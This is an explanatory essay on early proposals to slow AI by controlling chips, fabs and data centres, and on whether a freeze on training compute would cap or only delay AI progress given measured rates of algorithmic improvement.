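# Early proposals to control AI through chips and data centres, and what became of them

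## Computing power and the first proposals to control it

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a computer can do, and the word "compute" is also used for the hardware itself. AI systems need a great deal of compute. Between about 2000 and 2020, a few writers who feared that AI might slip out of human control suggested that governments could slow its development by regulating chip factories, forbidding faster processors, or monitoring large computers and deciding who may use them. Hardly anyone in power listened. In October 2022 the United States barred Chinese organisations from buying the chips most useful for AI, mainly to hold back a rival's technology and armed forces. Control over hardware then became part of AI policy, for a reason most of the early writers had not had in mind.

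### From the factory to the AI system

A modern chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Usually one company designs the circuit and another manufactures it, in a factory called a fab. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe how the chips that AI developers use are produced. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The American company NVIDIA designs most of the ones that go into data centres. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to project the circuit pattern onto the silicon.

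After testing, the chips go to data centres, industrial buildings with their own cooling and a large power supply. Operators there link tens of thousands of chips into a cluster, so that they can work on a single problem. A few very large companies own the clusters on which they build their AI. Most other developers rent time on a cluster, usually from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

Two units of computing have names that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a single multiplication, and is used to measure an amount of calculation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second, so it measures speed. The two units differ in the same way as litres and litres per minute.

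Anthony Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, gives the speed of an ordinary personal computer of his time as several billion operations per second. Current AI clusters are far faster. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, forecast that Colossus 2, a data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip with a top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a 2 followed by 15 zeros) when it works with short, imprecise numbers, as AI chips often do. The whole cluster would therefore reach roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, some hundreds of billions of times the speed of Berglas's computer. The comparison is crude because the two figures count slightly different kinds of operation, but correcting for precision would not change the ratio much.

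In October 2023 a US executive order told companies to notify the government of any AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is an amount of computing, and the time needed to reach it depends on a machine's speed. Berglas's computer would need about 600 million years. Colossus 2 would need about ten hours if every chip ran at top speed throughout, which never happens in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computers in Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts in November 2026, more than the average consumption of the city of San Diego, and a site that Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle could draw even more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

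Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by having a cluster process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model does its task well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but people request so many answers that inference uses more compute in total. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Google that inference took 60 per cent of the energy the company used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes a large cluster.

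### The writers, from Joy to Brundage

"Early" here means up to 2020, the year the company OpenAI published GPT-3. GPT-3 was a language model, a program that had learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It could then translate, answer questions and write simple computer code without separate training for each. Until then, people had mostly discussed advanced AI without discussing large training runs, but GPT-3 made that hard to do.

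Bill Joy was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had helped to design three families of microprocessor. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous parts of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, with inspections to verify compliance. He expected that by 2030 industry would mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for human-level machine intelligence. His call for restraint was a forerunner of later proposals, but he did not propose to control chips. He thought the technologies he feared would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials.

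In an essay that he published on his own website and revised until 2012, the computer scientist Berglas called for a moratorium on the production of faster computers. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who also published on his own site, argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) that worldwide regulation of chip factories could delay one kind of AI, the computer simulation of a human brain. Moore's law is the long-run trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years while calculation gets cheaper. Branwen examined only whether anyone could slow this trend, and expressly declined to argue that doing so would be good.

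Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, set out to survey every proposed response to catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). They circulated a first version of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* in 2013 and published it in a journal two years later (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). They supported regulation of AI research in general terms but did not think that giving up the technology was workable, and they classed hardware restrictions as a way of giving it up.

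In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively concluded that slower progress in hardware would be safer, but added that there seemed to be little anyone could do about its pace. Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, was more hopeful about using hardware to influence AI and less concerned with catastrophe. His paper *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) urged policymakers to treat hardware as a "tangible point of control" over AI's effects on privacy, jobs and the rivalry between the United States and China. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors, proposed ways for AI developers to prove what they said about their own systems, some of which relied on hardware.

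The seven works that appeared over these twenty years did not form a school of thought. The 33-page survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy covers proposals from research review boards to mergers of humans and machines, but it gives hardware restriction one paragraph of three sentences, which mentions only Berglas and Branwen. By 2015, according to a footnote in the survey, Berglas no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively. Branwen had never said that doing so was desirable. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues named Hwang as "among the first" to point out the importance of compute for governing AI, although Berglas had posted his essay ten years before Hwang's paper.

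### What powerful AI was supposed to be

Most of these writers had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy define it as a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including unfamiliar ones. The AI of their day could handle only a single task, such as chess or arithmetic. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Branwen discuss two ways to reach AGI.

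One was for researchers to work out the principles of intelligence and turn them into a program. Berglas suggested combining formal logic, statistical reasoning with probabilities, some neural networks and a few decision trees, in whatever mixture solved the problem. He granted that neural networks, the technique behind every large language model, had an "uncanny ability" to learn from noisy data, but suspected that they would be of limited use for higher reasoning, because what they learn is an unintelligible array of numbers. In his account, the obstacle to AI was that nobody knew how to write the software. Once that knowledge was close, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world might finish the job.

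The other way was whole brain emulation, also called uploading. Technicians would scan a human brain and run a simulation of it on a computer. This required a very detailed scan and a very fast computer, but no theory of intelligence. The speed needed depended on how much of the brain's detail the simulation had to include. The estimates that Branwen repeats range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. On the trends of the time, supercomputers would reach the lower figure in 2019 and the upper one in 2111. A program written from scratch might need as much computing power, or far less if programmers found shortcuts that evolution had missed.

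Neither picture leaves much room for a training run, a single huge calculation that happens before the system exists and that an inspector might notice. The early estimates are therefore nearly always of how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote two estimates for the human brain, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, alongside the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of the fastest supercomputer of November 2012. The executive order of 2023 instead uses the amount of computation used in training. This difference matters when comparing an early proposal with a recent law, because a limit on the speed of machines and a limit on the size of a calculation are different rules, even when both are expressed in powers of ten.

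Hwang and the Brundage group are the exceptions. They wrote after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet became the first system to get its error rate below 25 per cent in an annual image-recognition contest. Hwang assumes that AI means machine learning on GPUs, and distinguishes the chips that suit training from those that suit inference. For example, a phone that recognises faces has to save power, which matters much less in the data centre where the model was trained. The early period therefore has two parts, and the later one already looks much like the present.

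### Instruments and points of control

The proposals differ in what a government would do and at which stage it would intervene, from chip manufacturing to the AI system itself.

A government that monitors computing power learns who has it and what they use it for, but doesn't stop anyone from getting or using it. Under licensing, people need permission before they make, buy, export or use certain hardware, and the authority can attach conditions or refuse. A restriction sets a limit or ban that applies to everyone.

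Any of these measures can apply at the fab, where it affects which chips are made and how many. It can apply to the chip itself, through a rule about how fast a processor may be, where it may go or what functions it must contain. It can apply at the data centre, to many chips gathered in one place and the customers who rent them. It can also apply to an individual training run, whatever hardware the run uses.

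| Author | Instrument | Point of control |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Restricting, with monitoring to check compliance | None of the four; he aimed at research |
| Berglas | Restricting | Chip, through a ban on manufacture |
| Branwen | Restricting | Fab |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | Restricting, which they report and reject | Fab and chip |
| Bostrom | None worked out; slower hardware progress as a preference | None |
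| Hwang | Licensing, in the form of export controls (laws that require permission to send listed goods abroad) | Fab and chip |
| Brundage and co-authors | Monitoring | Chip and training run |

The placements in the table are approximate, and most of these writers would not have used its terms. Still, the proposals shift from outright bans in the earlier texts towards permissions and measurement in the later ones. Nobody on the list made the data centre the main point of control. Sastry and colleagues (2024) give it considerable attention, and one measure they examine would require cloud companies to report large training runs.

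### Slowing one thing and speeding another

The rationale for slowing computer hardware is differential technological development, the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection is there first. The principle comes from Bostrom, who had in mind above all technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote his definition and give a version for AI that concerns knowledge, in which work on making AI safe should outpace work on making it capable, so that the first AI to surpass human beings is a safe one.

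Berglas reasons this way without using the term. He thought that "Friendly" AI, a system programmed not to harm people, was probably wishful thinking, but he remarks that a limit on hardware need not stop anyone from researching it and would give them more time. Branwen applies the principle to brain emulation and AGI written from scratch. Slower hardware would delay emulation more, since emulation depends more on raw speed, so written AGI would be more likely to come first. That would be welcome to someone who fears emulated minds most, but it would not help someone with Berglas's fears.

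The same measure can therefore protect against one danger and hasten another, and it is often unclear whether a technology would raise or lower the overall risk. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might give a hostile AGI more machines to seize or might make the world's machines more resistant to attack. With hardware, there is a more basic uncertainty about how much a shortage of computing power would slow AI.

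## Whether limiting hardware limits AI

Anyone who wants to control AI through hardware has to assume that what an AI system can do depends on how much computing power its makers have. In the strong form of this assumption, nobody can build dangerous AI with less than some fixed amount of hardware, so a government can prevent dangerous AI altogether by keeping hardware below that amount. In the weak form, less hardware only delays dangerous AI.

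The early writers rarely said whether they meant that limiting hardware would delay AI or prevent it. Berglas hoped to put off disaster by "a few decades or centuries", and a delay of centuries is hard to tell from prevention. *Power and Presence*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), most plainly states the assumption that growth in computing power determines how soon intelligent machines arrive.

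### How much computing does a brain do?

In the 1990s no AI system was capable enough to measure, so people who wanted to know how much computing power intelligence requires looked at the human brain. Moravec started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whose nerve cells pick out edges and movement. Robot-vision programs need about a billion instructions per second to do much the same job. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so if the rest of it works about as efficiently, matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

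In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) counted connections instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and Bostrom assumed that each signal holds 5 bits of information. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to transmit one message. Moravec's figure, a thousand times smaller, holds only if programmers find a way to reproduce what a thousand neurons do together with much less computation than simulating each one would take.

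Berglas made a similar estimate to Moravec's, but based it on speech. He argued that desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and that the brain areas that do this take up well over 0.01 per cent of the brain's volume. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop should therefore match the whole brain. That is tens of trillions of operations per second, close to Moravec's figure.

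The estimates for whole brain emulation, which Branwen took from work by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, are higher and much further apart. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, the lowest is for a simulation that models populations of neurons, and the highest is for one that models the random behaviour of single molecules.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Compared with the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 (10¹⁶) |
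|---|---|---|
| Berglas, from speech recognition | some tens of trillions (10¹³) | less than a hundredth |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | a hundredth |
| Bostrom, from synapses | 10¹⁷ | 10 times |
| Emulation of neuron populations | 10¹⁸ | 100 times |
| Emulation of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁷ times |

The comparison is rough. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that brain estimates and supercomputer ratings count different kinds of operation and cannot be reliably converted from one to the other. That error is still small compared with a spread of thirty orders of magnitude.

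As long as computers keep getting faster at a steady rate, a wrong estimate of the brain changes a forecast only modestly, because a factor of a thousand is ten doublings. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. Supercomputers would then reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's own between 2015 and 2024. He estimated that a further error of a factor of ten would add only three to five years. For emulation, the uncertainty was too large for a useful forecast. It spanned 25 powers of ten, or 83 doublings, which is why the dates that Branwen repeats are 92 years apart.

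The uncertainty matters far more when hardware is limited, because once speeds stop rising, a factor of ten can decide whether the limit works. Suppose a world government had frozen supercomputers at their 2012 speed. If Moravec was right, the freeze would have come too late, since the fastest machine was already a hundred times as fast as a brain. If Bostrom was right, the fastest machine would have been ten times too slow, and a rich country could have made up the difference by linking ten of them. Only the high estimates for emulation would have left a comfortable margin. Nobody knew which estimate was right, but anyone who relied on the strong form of the premise needed to know.

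By 2012, machines had exceeded Moravec's figure a hundredfold, but nobody had built AGI. This did not settle the matter either. The figure may have been too low, or, as Sotala and Yampolskiy thought possible, hardware may have advanced faster than software, leaving spare computing power that a later program could use (a hardware overhang).

### Faster machines or a better idea

Branwen asked which kind of AI a hardware shortage would delay more, which let him avoid picking a number. He answered brain emulation, because people who design an AGI from scratch can hope for a mathematical insight that reduces the hardware they need. The argument in *Slowing Moore's Law* also applies in reverse, so slower progress in software and mathematics would make emulation more likely to come first. If hardware progress slowed too, the order might stay the same and both kinds of AI would just arrive later.

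Branwen's premise is therefore fairly strong for emulation but weak for designed AGI. In a footnote, he predicted that any real AI would probably blend the two, for instance as a vast neural network based on brain scans, with simpler programs replacing the parts that scientists already understood.

Berglas was in a more awkward position, because he feared designed AI but thought that hardware was rarely what held it back. He argued from genetics that the human genome would fit on an audio CD. Only a small part of it codes for genes, only some of those genes have to do with intelligence, and only about one per cent of that differs between humans and chimpanzees. Multiplying these fractions, he arrived at about 0.01 megabytes of difference between an ape's mind and a person's. He concluded that a very few clever insights might solve the problem of AI quite suddenly. He also called it a "major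 problem" for his proposal that existing computers might already be powerful enough, especially if someone combined them into supercomputers or botnets (networks of hijacked machines).

Together, these two beliefs leave little case for the moratorium. If only an idea is missing, and machines already on sale could run an AI built on it, a ban on faster machines comes too late. Berglas saw this and wrote that governments should ideally make new processors weaker and destroy the old ones.

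But his genetic argument is less damaging than he thought. It suggests that the starting program for a mind can be short, not that a mind needs little computing. A baby has that program and still needs years of learning before it can do much. Similarly, the program that trains a language model is short, and nearly all the computing goes into the learning.

Bostrom came closer to this in 1998. He expected that machines with enough hardware and the right sort of programming could learn as children do. But he thought that backpropagation, the usual method of correcting a neural network from its errors, worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, because training time rose too steeply with size. Developers now use backpropagation to train models with hundreds of billions of weights, in large part because they have much more computing power.

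### What deep learning did for the premise

The fundamentals of machine learning date from the 1950s, Hwang wrote in 2018, but for decades most computer scientists regarded neural networks as a slightly disreputable niche. Then the number of transistors on a chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009. Researchers used pictures from the web to assemble ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, and GPUs turned out to suit neural networks well. AlexNet's success followed in 2012. Hwang argues that even if the pictures had been available earlier, a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back. This is the weak form of the premise applied to the past, and it is fairly convincing because the basic idea had been around for half a century.

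He also thought that people who treated computing power as a mere quantity missed part of its effect. Hardware influences which methods researchers choose. A general-purpose chip runs almost anything, but slowly, while a specialised chip runs a few things fast and is hard to adapt once in use. GPUs do many small calculations at once because computer graphics needs that, and neural networks happen to need it too. If researchers choose methods that suit the hardware they have, a shortage would change the direction of their work as well as its speed.

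Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and Compute* (2018) how many operations had gone into training well-known AI systems since 2012. Where a paper described the network and its training data in enough detail, they counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they assumed the developers had achieved. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, more than an elevenfold increase each year. It had grown over 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Moore's law would have given a factor of seven over the same period. Most of the rest came from developers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

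This made the premise look much stronger, but it shows only that developers used more compute, not what they could have done without it. Hernandez and Tom Brown took up that question two years later in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Even as the largest training runs grew enormously, any given result took steadily less compute to reach.

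In 2013, Katja Grace examined several decades of progress in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware. By those figures, halting hardware improvements would have eliminated between half and two thirds of the progress in these fields. Grace thought her estimates of algorithmic progress were somewhat optimistic, because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast.

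### Two years with the hardware frozen

Improvement in methods that gives the same ability for less compute goes by the name of algorithmic progress, and its rate largely decides what a limit on hardware would achieve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for recent models. They took 1,324 test results, from 179 models on 38 tests, and fitted a single scale of capability to all of them. They then related each model's score to its training compute with the equation

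C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score and F is the number of operations used in training. The number k expresses how much extra compute helps, and b expresses how good the developers' methods are.

To find k, they compared models that a developer had trained with the same methods at different sizes, so that the models differed mainly in compute. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For compute alone to produce that rise, F would have to grow by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Developers therefore needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same score.

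Suppose that governments freeze training compute in December 2026 and that methods keep improving at this rate. Developers would get the effect of six times the compute after one year and 36 times after two. With a run of 10²⁶ operations, they could then train a system that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations with the methods of 2026. The same gains would also let smaller machines train existing systems. If a system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, eight H100s working at half their top speed could train it in a year using the methods of early 2030. A government that had relied on the strong form of the premise would face serious problems within a few years.

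Freezing hardware would still slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues find that the scores of leading models have risen by about 0.55 a year and that better methods alone would raise them by about 0.3, so a freeze would cut the pace by a little under half. With better methods alone, the step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5, about 0.55 on this scale, would take nearly two years. Others attribute a larger share of progress to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years.

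The sixfold figure is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models give a factor of four and the LLaMA 3.1 models a factor of twenty, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. An earlier study led by Ho, published in 2024, found threefold progress a year for language models between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it identified the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line through them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depended on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. This is a good objection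 to using 60 as a measure of progress in the best methods, but it matters less to a regulator who wants to know how soon other developers can match a compute-heavy model with far less compute.

| Gain in efficiency each year | Source | Effect of two years with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest estimate in Ho and colleagues | 1× |
| 3× | The 2024 study | 9× |
| 6× | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 36× |
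| 16× | Lower estimate by MIRI | 256× |
| 60× | Upper estimate by MIRI | 3,600× |

### Do better methods need bigger computers?

All these rates come from years when compute was growing fast, and the example assumes they would hold after that growth stopped. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues openly make this second assumption, because they did not have enough data to test it.

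Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for those they had not tested, the total stayed below a hundredfold.

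Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In their experiments, it needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data adds another factor of 3.7, also mainly at large scale. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress they could account for.

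If they are right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas was a single idea whose benefit grew as computers did. If compute were frozen, that benefit would stop growing, and progress would be slow until somebody found another such idea. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that a method that helps only at large scale is hard to discover without large computers. However, their own experiments were small, with at most 29 million weights in a model, and the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating far beyond the data.

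In the usual model, AI capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so capability keeps rising as long as A does, even when T is frozen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Once A has caught up with T, capability stays at T × T until somebody builds more hardware. Two more years of research would then leave capability unchanged, whereas in the earlier example they multiplied it by 36. In this case, a hardware limit would cap capability, much as the strong form of the premise requires.

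The same paper offers another explanation of the finding by Gundlach and colleagues, which points the opposite way. Perhaps researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they had ever larger computers and were looking for ways to use them. If compute were frozen, they would look for methods that suit the computers they had. This is close to Hwang's point that hardware influences the choice of method. Measurements made while compute was growing cannot show how far researchers would adapt to a freeze.

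*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute was used to develop them. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training runs because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

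The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, ran on one machine with eight GPUs and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A single H100 could repeat them all in a day. The original machine's top speed was 8.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which by coincidence is almost Moravec's figure for a human brain.

Barnett's count probably makes innovation seem to need less compute than it does. It includes only what the inventors published, so it leaves out failed experiments and many of the later large-scale tests, and it gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. The compute used to develop new methods was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and some would turn to problems that need less of it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how much researchers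 can achieve this way, since the model came close to the leading models of the time despite restrictions on its developers' hardware.

The two sets of findings are more compatible than they first appear. The transformer took little computing power to invent, and its advantage was already visible on a small machine, but getting the full benefit took very large machines. A freeze at the 2026 level would leave those machines running, so their owners could still exploit any new idea that works at that scale, but they would lose the extra benefit that comes from hardware growth itself. A factor of 36 is therefore probably too high for the two-year example, though a factor of 1 would require researchers to run out of ideas that suit the hardware they have.

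Developers with less hardware would gain less from such ideas, but this is only limited reassurance for a government worried about small secret projects, because "small" in these experiments means very small by present standards. The eight H100s of the earlier example would do about twenty times as many operations in a year as the level Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Secrecy among leading companies might protect a government better. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that these companies may keep their best methods to themselves, which would slow everyone else's improvement.

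The example could also be wrong in the other direction. It takes the rate of progress as given, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett warns that models able to automate this research could speed up algorithmic progress by running on existing hardware, without any new training runs.

### What a delay requires

Limiting hardware would delay AI, and the delay could be substantial. At the sixfold rate, progress would slow by nearly half, and by more if new methods depend on growing computers. Limiting hardware would cap AI's progress only in something like the extreme case, where research can go only so far with a fixed amount of compute, and nobody has shown that AI research has such a ceiling.

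If methods keep improving, the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, and any legal limit has to fall with it. Barnett thinks that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer GPU could train such a system. He therefore includes limits on research in his plan for restraining AI, and says that governments would probably need some such limits to hold AI back for more than a few months. Berglas had turned to chips because he thought that stopping the spread of knowledge was hopeless. A government that wanted a long delay would have to attempt this as well as controlling chips, as Joy had proposed in 2000.

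## Chip factories as the point of control

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls every later stage. It works only if customers cannot find another supplier for at least some years. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen argued that chip factories, or fabs, were a chokepoint. He compared the industry to a bow tie, because materials, tools and skills from all over the world come together in a handful of fabs, and the chips then go into every kind of machine. He concluded that a government that wanted to slow computing should take control of the fabs.

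His argument has five steps:

1. The supply of cheap, fast chips affects which kind of advanced AI arrives first, and when.
2. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, in a few enormous factories.
3. Economies of scale keep production concentrated, so regulation would not scatter it among many small factories.
4. Nobody can build and run an advanced fab in secret.
5. Governments, and only governments, could therefore slow progress in computing by regulating the fabs.

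Only the first step is about AI. The other four are about the chip industry, and there Branwen had figures.

### How concentrated chipmaking is

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area. Each generation has needed a more expensive factory. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the cost of a new factory at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2012 TSMC was building one for at least $9.3 billion and planning another for $26 billion, about what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

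Moore's second law is the rule that the cost of a fab doubles every three or four years. Branwen's own figures rise more slowly, from $1.5 billion to $9.3 billion in 14 years, or one doubling about every five years. At one doubling every three years, the 2012 fab would have cost about $38 billion. He thought the price might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. He later added a figure of more than $32 billion for TSMC's 2028 generation, which makes the early part of that range look unlikely.

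Still, few companies can pay such sums. Branwen cites a count from July 2012 that found 20 manufacturers of 130 nm chips, which were already old, and only five of 22 or 20 nm chips, then the newest generation. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a fuller count in *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020). They counted the companies that in 2019 could make or planned to make chips of a given generation or newer.

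| Generation | First mass production | Chipmakers in 2019 | Of these, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 72 | 18 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 |

The three companies in the last two rows are TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, and in 2020 only TSMC and Samsung were manufacturing at 5 nm. So the industry became more concentrated after 2012, as Branwen expected. But the table also lists 16 companies at 22 nm, where he counted five. Some of the difference is probably due to different counting rules, and the rest arises because more companies master a technology as it ages. Chipmaking has a chokepoint only at its newest generation, so a government that controlled the leading makers would have much less control over chips ten years older.

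### Would regulation scatter the industry?

Branwen argued that pressure on large fabs would not simply drive production into many smaller ones, because the economies of scale were too great. In manufacturing generally, the more units a factory has made, the cheaper and better the next one becomes. His example was one of the first computers, which engineers at Princeton built in the 1940s with 3,474 vacuum tubes. More than half were a cheap mass-market type, and the engineers learned that tubes from the largest production runs failed less often than expensive ones sold as long-lived. If regulation did break up the industry, small fabs would make more expensive chips and improve them more slowly, so the regulator would still get what it wanted.

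This argument is good for companies but weaker for states, which do not need to make a profit. The US National Security Agency has owned a small fab at its headquarters for decades. Branwen notes that around 2000 it was known to make 500 to 1,000 nm chips, while commercial makers had reached 180 nm. A state can therefore keep a small fab running if it accepts old technology. A large state fab might do better. Khan and Flynn found that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, received state subsidies worth over 40 per cent of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for Intel, TSMC and Samsung.

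The claim that chip factories, or fabs, are hard to hide is the easiest of the five steps to defend. One Intel fab had 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls in which chips are made. Fabs can need 40 miles of pipe for purified water, and one drew 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity. To build its Fab 42, Intel brought in the world's largest land-based crane, in about 250 truckloads. Branwen contrasts fabs with illegal drugs, which small laboratories make using century-old methods. However, a fab doesn't need to be secret if its own government wants it.

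Branwen also argued that governments could use this position. He said the decades through which Moore's law had held did not show that it was unstoppable, because nobody had seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised chip research, first to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and later to help their economies. If research ended, the existing fabs would find a few more savings and then prices would level off. If research continued without large fabs, each advance would reach only small, expensive batches of chips. The measures he listed ranged from withdrawing subsidies to regulation and penalties. In 2012 every leading fab seemed to be in the United States or an allied country, so a few friendly governments could have acted together.

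He did not hide the costs. Computing power would stay expensive, which would hurt poor countries in particular, and slower economic growth costs lives.

### What the Thai floods show

Since nobody had tried to slow Moore's law, Branwen looked for accidents that had done something similar. In October 2011 floods struck the centre of Thailand's hard-drive industry, which had a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive that March for $51. The price of storage usually halved every year, so such a drive should have cost about $25 a year later, but it cost $100. One expected halving had not happened and an earlier one had reversed, so he concluded in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the floods had set hard drives back by two years.

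Backblaze, a company that stores data for customers, had a similar experience. It paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and did not see that price again until September 2013.

Branwen also claimed that prices had not caught up with their old trend after the shortage, as they might have if research had continued during it. He made four predictions of prices up to August 2014, assuming that storage would at least go back to halving in price each year. All four were too optimistic. For the last date he predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar and found 33.

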